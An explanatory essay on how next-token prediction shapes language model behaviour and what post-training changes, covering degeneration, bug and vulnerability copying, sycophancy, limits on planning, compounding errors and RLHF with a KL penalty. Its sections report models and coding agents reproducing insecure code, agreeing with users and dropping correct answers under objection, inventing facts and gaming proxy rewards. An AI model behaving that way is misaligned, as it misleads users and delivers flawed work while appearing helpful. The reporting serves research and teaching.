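Next-token prediction trains a model to give probability to joke answers as well as expert ones, because KL(P‖Q) heavily penalises a model (Q) for leaving out continuations that are common in the training data (P). Researchers call this mode-covering behaviour, where a mode is a cluster of likely continuations, such as jokes.

Imagine a prompt with 100 possible continuations. People write only ten of them, five good answers and five jokes, each 10% of the time. The other 90 are nonsense. A perfect predictor would joke half the time. Here are two imperfect ones:

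| | Narrow model | Broad model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How it spreads its probability | 99% over the good answers, 1% over everything else | evenly over all 100 |
| Good answers | 99% | 5% |
| Nonsense | 0.9% | 90% |
| Expected loss | 5.39 | 4.61 |

Any user would choose the narrow model, but the broad one has the lower loss because half of what people write here is jokes, and the narrow model gives each joke a probability of about 1 in 9,500. Real language models are far better than the broad model, but the loss also pushes them to predict what people write, whether or not it is helpful.

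The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), averages over the model's outputs. It would penalise the model heavily for producing nonsense but only slightly for leaving out the jokes, which is closer to what a user wants from a single response. Covering many modes is still useful for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

### Why the most likely text can be dull

A program could try to avoid the mixture by always choosing the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random. This can work well for short factual answers. In the first example, if the correct answer has only one wording and the wrong answers all differ from each other, the correct answer is the most likely at 47%, so the program would always choose it.

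Choosing a likely continuation can go badly wrong with longer texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and generated the rest with beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by keeping the most promising partial texts at each step. The output soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they widened the search to 64 or more partial texts, the two larger GPT-2 models produced no text at all.

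The model assigned human writing a lower probability than the text that beam search produced. The human writing also varied more, with predictable words next to surprising ones. Even a perfect predictor would show something like this. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs. A typical sequence has about 40 tails. Similarly, text that contains only the most likely choices lacks the surprises usually found in human writing.

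GPT-2 also had trouble stopping once it began repeating a phrase, because each time the phrase occurred, the model gave it a higher probability of occurring again.

Drawing tokens directly from GPT-2's probabilities avoided the loops but produced gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which together receive too much probability. If just 1% of the probability at each step goes to unsuitable tokens, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total and draws only from those. Suppose three tokens have 60%, 25% and 10%, and thousands of others share the last 5%. If the chosen total is 95%, the program keeps those three and rescales their probabilities to about 63%, 26%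 and 11%.

Researchers disagreed about the cause. Holtzman and colleagues thought that maximising probability was the wrong way to generate open-ended text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective, which they argued makes a model assign too much probability to repetition and common words. They added a penalty for these during training, and the new models wrote less repetitive text with about the same perplexity. This is also a problem for using loss as a measure, since loss barely changed even though readers could see the difference. Both studies used small models by today's standards, so their rates of repetition don't show how often current assistants repeat themselves.

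### Copying the flaws in a prompt

Mistakes in a prompt are evidence about its author. Go back to the experts, laypeople and jokers, and suppose that the prompt already contains three answers by the same person. If all three are right, the next is right 74% of the time. If all three are wrong, the figure is 12%, because the author is now very probably a joker. (This assumes that, for a given kind of author, one mistake doesn't make another more likely.)

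OpenAI researchers ran a similar experiment on Codex, a version of GPT trained further on code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They gave the model 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples with either correct solutions or subtle bugs, such as counting one step too few. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

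*Inverse Scaling* points out that larger models still wrote more correct code even after buggy examples, though they improved less with size than they did after clean ones. The Codex researchers thought it unlikely that the model did worse simply because the prompts were strange, since public code is full of such bugs and the training data included many of them. They called the result misalignment because the user had asked for better code and the model could have written it.

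Later studies found larger effects, but for partly different reasons. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to finish a program that began with code containing a potential bug. The share of correct programs fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. The models did better with no partial code at all, at 4–9%. To write a correct program, they had to work around the flaw, which is harder than ignoring a bad example, so the drop may reflect a lack of skill as much as imitation.

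Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, cut off real Java programs just before a line that had once contained a bug. Seven models were about as likely to write a buggy line as the corrected one, averaging 149 buggy completions and 151 correct ones. Of the bugs they wrote, 44% matched the historical bug exactly, as did 83% of GPT-4o's. Exact matches were so common that the models had probably memorised some of the old code, which is a cruder kind of imitation than inferring that the author is careless.

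Current coding agents still have this tendency. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. When that code was less secure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average. In a second experiment, three of the agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated existing ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were correct and secure was only 3.4% lower than when there were no existing applications. The effect therefore depends heavily on how closely the existing code resembles the task.

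Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents found the vulnerability 70% of the time, so failure to recognize it explains only a minority of the cases. But these agents have been through extensive post-training, and developers usually want them to follow existing code, so it is hard to tell how much of the copying comes from pretraining and how much from learning to match a project's style.

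### Agreeing with the user

A model that predicts text well may also agree with users without any training to please them, because people who state a political view usually go on to write things that fit it. Researchers have often blamed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on training with human preferences.

Yang and colleagues traced sycophancy through the training of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models on three tests:

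| Test | Base | After SFT | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Validates the user or avoids a direct challenge when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |
| Drops a correct answer after the user argues against it | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |

A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test, so about half of the final models' lean towards those views was already in the base models. Most of the increase in flattering advice came instead with SFT, when the models learned from examples of assistants' answers. Preference training added little on average, but it may have contributed indirectly, because other models that had been through preference training wrote many of the SFT examples.

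Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the named option, and shifted further when the speaker was a professor than when the speaker was a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this shift was priming, since "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about which answer is correct, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

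After post-training, the models changed their answers less often in this test, but only because they started out more certain. For example, a suggestion that makes the wrong option ten times as likely relative to the right one will overturn a 5 to 1 preference for the right option but not a 50 to 1 preference, although its influence is the same in both cases.

The second kind of deference appeared when researchers replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a model's correct answer. The base models mostly kept their answers. The released models changed more than half of the answers they held least firmly and some of those they held most firmly. An objection without a reason is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so these changes look more like a learned habit of giving in than a prediction about the truth.

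Yang and colleagues' third test seems to contradict this, since their base models gave in more often than the final ones. But their simulated users argued at length and cited sources, and the models wrote free answers instead of choosing a letter. Base models may change their answers in response to an argument in the text but not a bare complaint. Neither study tested large current models this way, and the evidence on what causes models to give in is still unsettled.

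### Prompting a base model into an assistant

If context determines which author a model imitates, a developer can write a context that makes a helpful answer the likely continuation. Askell, Bai and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. In each, the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning.

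The prompt worked surprisingly well on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers had written about 200 pairs of responses to test whether a model preferred the more helpful, honest or harmless one. The prompt improved the scores, and larger models gained more. Harmlessness scores improved too, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed an assistant refusing a harmful request. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but less with it.

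The larger models lost little ability when given the prompt. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models even wrote better code with it, perhaps because it made competent programming more likely. Smaller models did worse with the prompt, and Askell and colleagues suspected that its length confused them. Human testers found prompted models more helpful as size increased, up to 13 billion parameters. Those tests didn't include unprompted models because they probably would not have kept to the format of a conversation.

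A long prompt also takes up room that the user's text could fill. The obvious fix is to train the model on the 14 conversations, but that teaches something different. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has them in its prompt expects 64 next, while a model trained on the list learns only that such lists are common. They therefore used context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to give the same probabilities as the original model with it. If C is the prompt, p₀ the original model and p the new one, the loss is

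KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

The new model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, but testers preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

Chat formatting does not always make a helpful answer the likely continuation. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a chat-formatted message that contained only "{prompt}", a placeholder programmers use to mark where text will go. The model responded with the rest of a Python script. The exchange looked like part of a program, so more code was a likelier continuation than a chat reply.

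Prompting is more deeply limited in making models honest. The prompted models still made up information when people talked to them. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompt might only lead a model to imitate the honest assistants in its training text. Such a model could imply that it can book a flight, because a human assistant could. An honest answer depends on what the model itself can do, and text written before the model existed contains little information about that.

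## Does predicting human text set a limit on ability?

The training objective does not limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote its training text, even if the model repeats their misconceptions and copies their bugs. Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, and even small models predict web text better than people do. The more serious arguments for a limit are that next-token prediction may fail to teach some skills and that errors may build up when a model writes at length.

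### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the risks of AI, argued against a limit in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the page only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reads the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the primes. Take the line "8633, 89, 97" and treat each number as one token. A model that can't factor might spread its probability evenly over the 24 primes small enough to be the lesser factor, for a loss of 3.18 nats on "89". A model that can factor has a loss near zero. If the primes were large enough, no person could factor the product, but a model that could would still have a lower loss.

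Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. In the results section of a scientific paper, researchers report what they observed, but a model has to anticipate those findings to predict the text well. A writer may revise a verse for an hour, while the model has to predict each word immediately. Someone can misremember a date without effort, but a model has to represent that person well enough to predict which wrong date they will give. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress, who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

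Commenters on the post mostly accepted its conclusion but disputed its claim that the training task is harder than being a human. One replied that people also attempt tasks that demand more than human ability. Yudkowsky endorsed a weaker claim, that human ability isn't enough to do the training task perfectly, which is also true of chess. The weaker claim is still enough to rebut the view that human data must produce human-level ability.

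The argument concerns which abilities the objective rewards, and training may not produce them. A skill that helps predict very few tokens barely lowers the average loss, so training rewards it only weakly. Even a model that knows more than an author will predict what the author would write, so a model could have abilities beyond the authors' and rarely show them in its output.

### People and models at the same task

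Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess each next token in passages from web pages, showing them the right token after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

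Some of the gap arose because some tokens are word fragments, and people don't naturally think in fragments. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but the models stayed ahead.

A single guess also ignores the rest of the probability distribution, so a second game estimated people's perplexity. Since nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, players saw two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. The answers give ratios between token probabilities, which are enough to recover the probability of a token. If a token is twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as the only other, its probability is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. The researchers estimated this sum from a sample of alternatives, and people's perplexity was worse than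 that of the GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This estimate is rough, and less reliable than the result of the first game, because players could choose among only 11 preset probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and overconfident answers raise perplexity a lot.

People nevertheless write far more coherent text than GPT-2 does. A person can write well by finding one good continuation, but to predict well a model must assign the right probability to every possible one, including rare names that few readers would know. Human-level prediction is therefore a poor milestone for other abilities, and models passed it while they were still bad at most of what developers wanted from them.

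### Outplaying the players

Chess offers a cleaner test because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the text of games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text included neither images of the board nor the rules. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

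The models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours the most likely tokens when it draws from a model's distribution. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token.

The mathematics explains why temperature matters. If k players are equally likely to have made any given move, the ideal predictor's distribution is the average of theirs:

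f(move | position) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(move | position)

If a program samples its moves from the average of several players' choices, its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. Picking the most likely move instead amounts to a majority vote. Suppose that in every position three players out of five find the good move and the other two blunder in different ways. If the players all blunder equally often, each is right 60% of the time. A program that samples from the average is also right 60% of the time, while one that picks the most likely move is always right.

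In the real games, lowering the temperature raised the 1000-ceiling model's chance of choosing Stockfish's top move from 23% to 30%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only about two percentage points per move, but by much more in a few positions, presumably those where players often blunder. The model was still weak for a chess program and tended to lose to Stockfish's lowest level.

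The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed it. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were too uniform, and the moves in common positions did vary less in that set than in the other two. A vote removes only mistakes that differ from player to player, so if most players make the same mistake, the vote always repeats it.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with facts about fictional people and places. They created simulated experts, each with its own random errors, and trained GPT-2 on their writing. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

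They also describe how a model can surpass every author without a vote if experts write mostly about what they know. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and who each write 80% of the text in their own field. A model that samples from the mixture is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time in both fields. Each expert, tested on both fields equally, is right 60% of the time. The averaging argument doesn't apply here because the experts aren't equally likely to have written a given text.

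Third, a model could combine facts that no single author knew together. If one author writes that a composer was born in a certain town and another writes which river runs through that town, a model that learns to chain such facts can name the river that runs through the composer's birthplace. All three possibilities take a model beyond any individual author, but Zhang and colleagues say that their chess result gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

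### What teacher forcing can fail to teach

The strongest argument for a limit starts with teacher forcing. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real earlier tokens, however badly it would have predicted them, whereas when it generates text it continues from its own. Teacher forcing is efficient, but it can reveal part of an answer that the model was supposed to work out.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a small task to show this. Several paths of equal length lead outward from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the end of one path, and the model has to write out that path from the centre. An easy solution is to trace the path back from the named end and then reverse it.

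Teacher forcing makes that solution hard to learn. Once the model has seen the first point on the correct path, it can find every later point by looking up which connection starts at the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Only the first point requires looking ahead, so the model has to learn to look ahead from that one token. This is hard because the model gets the token right only if every step of its hidden calculation is right. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one predicts the token no better than a bad one.

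Models trained this way fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but did no better on new graphs than picking a path at random. Both GPT-2 and Mamba failed, so the problem isn't specific to transformers. Given a wrong first point, most models followed that path to its end, as expected if they had learned the cheat. Even models trained from scratch learned the task when the answers were reversed so that each path began at the named end.

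They suspected that the problem extends to other work that needs planning. A novelist may invent a backstory before the conflict it explains, but the conflict comes first in the text a model is trained on. They did not test this, and later studies have narrowed the claim considerably.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the task learnable on small graphs while keeping next-token training, either by hiding some of the earlier answer tokens, by mixing paths of different lengths, or by naming a random point on the path instead of its end. Some of these changes leave the cheat available. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs to build up the full calculation from easier sub-problems, which the original task had removed. None of the methods worked well on larger graphs.

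Nagarajan also co-wrote a partial reply, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), in which models memorised one huge graph during training instead of reading a new one in each prompt. The models then found paths they had never seen, on graphs of up to 50,000 points, even when their only training in path-finding was to predict the difficult first point. They had stored points on the same path close together in their internal representations, which reduced a calculation of up to ten steps to a search for the nearest neighbour. It is still unclear why training produces this arrangement when a plain list of connections would fit the data as well.

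A limit remains on planning that a model has to do without writing out its reasoning. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used the same kind of graph, asked only for the first point and trained each model on a single path length. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, where Bachmann and Nagarajan had seen complete failure. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five steps. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, managed seven from examples in its prompt. Models fine-tuned on six-step problems stayed at chance, but models fine-tuned on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, so they could carry out a longer calculation than they could discover in training.

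When Xu and colleagues trained models to trace the path back in text before answering, the models solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates. Models therefore seem able to learn planning from next-token prediction when the text includes the intermediate steps or easier cases to build on, but they learn poorly when it gives only the result of a long calculation, as finished human writing often does. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once can also help with this task, though that changes the training objective.

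### When the right answer is improbable text

Some tasks have one correct answer however odd it looks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would do worse on such tasks when the answer is an unlikely string of words. They tested this with simple ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet, and with lists of words to reverse. The table includes results for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that the same researchers tested in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024):

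| Task | Model | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding a cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Decoding a cipher | o1-preview | 92% | 47% |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |

Rare tasks were harder too. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often in web text, and GPT-4 did it correctly for 328. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. When decoding a cipher with an unusual shift, it produced a fluent sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

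One would expect this if a model combines uncertain evidence from the task with its knowledge of what people usually write. Suppose its decoding favours the correct word by 50 to 1, but another word is 200 times as common in that position. The model then gives the wrong word four times the probability of the correct one. This is sensible when predicting smudged or misspelt text but a mistake when solving a cipher. The mistake matters less as the model decodes more reliably, because strong enough evidence outweighs any difference in how common the words are.

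OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answers, and the gains were large. Its accuracy on the least probable cipher answers was close to GPT-4's on the most probable ones. The difference between common and rare tasks nearly vanished on the original tests, but it returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tests harder, for example by asking o1 to put words that all began with "i" in reverse alphabetical order. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. In forming acronyms, it used far more tokens for the rare version of the task than for the common one, although it scored at least 99.9% on both.

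These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably score much higher on the same ciphers. The lasting finding is that training for correct answers reduced the models' bias towards probable text but did not remove it.

### Do errors compound?

Another argument concerns length. If a model has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, and no mistake can be undone, the probability that it completes n steps correctly is

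(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan trace versions of this argument about compounding errors to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and to older work on imitation.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that a model makes no mistakes on half of all problems and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it now completes 57% of the 100-step problems.

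Mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that, on most of its tasks, models were less accurate after getting more of the earlier parts wrong. Reasoning models showed the same weakness, and asking for step-by-step work made no difference. A model that errs on 0.1% of steps until its first mistake and on 20% afterwards would get about 1% of all steps wrong over runs of 100 steps, as in the original example, but 90% of its runs would be flawless. At the same overall error rate, clustered mistakes spoil fewer runs, but the failed runs contain many more mistakes.

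The error rate can rise with length even without an earlier mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that a reasoning trace is flawless. The exponent in this bound includes the square of the number of steps, so the bound eventually falls faster than the simple formula. But the paper distinguishes a flawless trace from a correct final answer, since a model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer.

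The ability to recover from mistakes probably matters most. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program built around the model could check each step and backtrack when one fails. If the checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and the model redoes those steps correctly, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the model completes about 90% of the 100-step problems. Software can reject every invalid step in formal mathematics, but mistakes in an essay or a business plan are harder to detect, so the original argument is stronger there.

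Errors can compound when a learner copies an expert, because one mistake can put the learner in situations the expert never met, where it keeps failing. Earlier theoretical results in imitation learning allowed the damage to grow with the square of the sequence length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training with log loss, the loss used in next-token prediction, can avoid this growth.

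A simplified case shows why. Suppose the expert gives one fixed response to each prompt. Training chooses among a million candidate models that also give fixed responses, and one of them matches the expert exactly. A candidate that makes at least one mistake on 2% of prompts has a 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about two in a billion, of matching the expert on 1,000 random training examples. The chance that at least one candidate this bad matches on all of them is below 0.2%. This holds whether the responses are ten tokens long or ten thousand, because one wrong token anywhere rules a candidate out.

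The guarantee holds only if some candidate matches the expert and the number of candidates doesn't grow too quickly with the length of the text. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that when no candidate matches, next-token prediction can produce a model much worse than the best candidate, by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Other methods could avoid this given enough data, but they might require an impractical amount of computation. No real model matches the distribution of human text exactly, so errors could compound in practice, though the theory doesn't predict how badly they will in any particular model.

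### Pretraining alone and the full pipeline

People who call current systems "just next-token predictors" often treat the training task as a description of how the system works. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a confusion of levels and argues that people are predictors of their next sensation in the same sense. The analogy doesn't show what goes on inside a model, but it is a fair reason not to infer a limit on ability from the name of the training objective.

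Systems that add reinforcement learning and search to pretraining are now clearly not limited to the ability of the people who wrote their training text. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026), reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, 2026. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. None of the people who wrote the training text had proved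 either result.

These results don't show how much of the ability came from pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result whether or not anyone would have written it, and search allows many failed attempts for each success. Either could have turned knowledge already in the base model into a proof, or built skills that the base model lacked. The chess and fictional-fact experiments show that prediction alone can take a model beyond its individual sources, but their tasks are much easier than solving an open problem in mathematics.

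Researchers could settle the question by training a model only on human text, skipping all later training, and testing it on problems that people solved after its data ended. They would still have to decide how many attempts to allow, since sampling thousands of answers and checking them is already a form of search. Developers have little reason to run the experiment. Looking back at Yudkowsky's post, one commenter observed that the question of a model trained only to predict human text had become academic by 2024, because developers were already adding synthetic data and other kinds of training.

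## What does post-training correct, and what does it leave in place?

Post-training makes a model far more likely to respond helpfully, and it needs very little data compared with pretraining. So far it seems to work mostly by changing how often a model produces things it could already produce, so the result depends heavily on the base model. Developers also still need a measurable proxy for what they want, such as the approval of human raters or a passed test in place of likely text, and models can learn to satisfy these measures in ways nobody intended.

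### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and they called the prediction objective misaligned. They then trained GPT-3 further in three stages, with the help of about 40 contractors:

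1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which OpenAI's customers had submitted. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers written by models. The researchers trained a reward model, which gives an answer a single score, to predict the rankings.
3. The SFT model answered 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

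Since SFT is still next-token prediction, a perfect predictor of the demonstrations would reproduce the contractors' mistakes along with their good answers. Loss on held-out demonstrations was also a poor measure of quality. It rose after one epoch, but longer training still improved both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings, so the researchers trained for 16 epochs.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If r_w is its score for the answer a contractor preferred and r_l its score for the other, the loss is

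−ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The predicted chance that the contractor will choose the higher-scoring answer is 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2.

The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias, and it still sometimes invented facts or missed false premises in questions.

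RL made the model worse at some other tasks, including answering questions about a passage, choosing the likely continuation of an event and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into RL, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. The final recipe therefore used next-token prediction in pretraining, SFT and RL.

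### Rewards from checkable answers

Developers have since added a lot of RL on tasks where a program can check the result. The program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs tests on its code, so no reward model is needed to predict people's opinions. Developers often use GRPO for this, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

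Before 2024, AI labs devoted most of their computing power to pretraining, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, a training-data supplier, who said reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures cover only one supplier, but they fit the general trend.

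### The optimum under a KL penalty

Ouyang and colleagues did not simply maximise the reward. They also penalised the model for moving away from the SFT model, because a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Leave aside the mixed-in pretraining text, and let π₀ be the starting model, π the trained one and r(y) the reward for answer y. For a given prompt, RL then maximises

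E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results.

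Suppose good answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0. The multiplier for good answers is then e⁴, or about 55, when β = 0.25, and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

| Probability of a good answer at the start | At the optimum, β = 0.25 | At the optimum, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.9996 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |

The effect of RL depends heavily on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to good answers. Training with the same reward can nearly solve a task for one base model and barely improve another. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

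The optimum also preserves the relative probabilities of answers with the same reward. If one was nine times as likely as another at the start, it is still nine times as likely afterwards. A base model's stylistic habits, the examples it uses most often and any errors the grader can't detect therefore remain unless they happen to correlate with something the grader rewards.

The penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from pretraining, so it stays small if the model stops telling jokes. It also limits the damage that RL does to calibration. In the earlier example of two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the optimum with β = 0.25 gives the first answer a probability of about 77% instead of 100%.

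### Where practice departs from the formula

If a developer makes β very small or sets it to zero, little or nothing in the objective ties the model to its starting point, and the best policy is to give the answer with the highest reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this preference for a single best behaviour as typical of classical RL and a poor fit for applications that need variety. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers changed β from 0.04 to 0 in two training runs and left everything else the same. With the penalty, a preference the model was picking up tended to swing back after each move, and removing the penalty largely eliminated this tendency.

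Repeating the process also weakens the tie to the base model. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum with β = 0.25 four times, each time starting from the previous result. The four multipliers combine to e¹⁶, so an answer that began with a probability of one in a million ends up at about 90%.

The formula assumes that RL takes every possible answer into account, but in practice RL learns only from the answers it samples. If a good answer has a probability of one in a million and the model writes eight answers to each of 31,000 prompts, there is only a 22% chance that any of the 248,000 answers is good.

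RL can strengthen a model's existing habits, but neural networks also generalise, so rewarding one answer can make similar ones more likely elsewhere. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives examples of both effects from a simple game in which a key usually works but the agent sometimes does better with a hammer. When the switch to the hammer was rare in the training text, RL strengthened the habit of using the key. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned to make it. In one run, RL never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet the probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The paper's title therefore describes a run as a whole well, but not every decision within it.

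### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about how much post-training elicits abilities that a base model already has and how much it teaches new ones. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the distinction matters for safety, because someone with few resources may be able to unlock a dangerous ability the model already has. Teaching the model an ability it lacks takes more data and computation.

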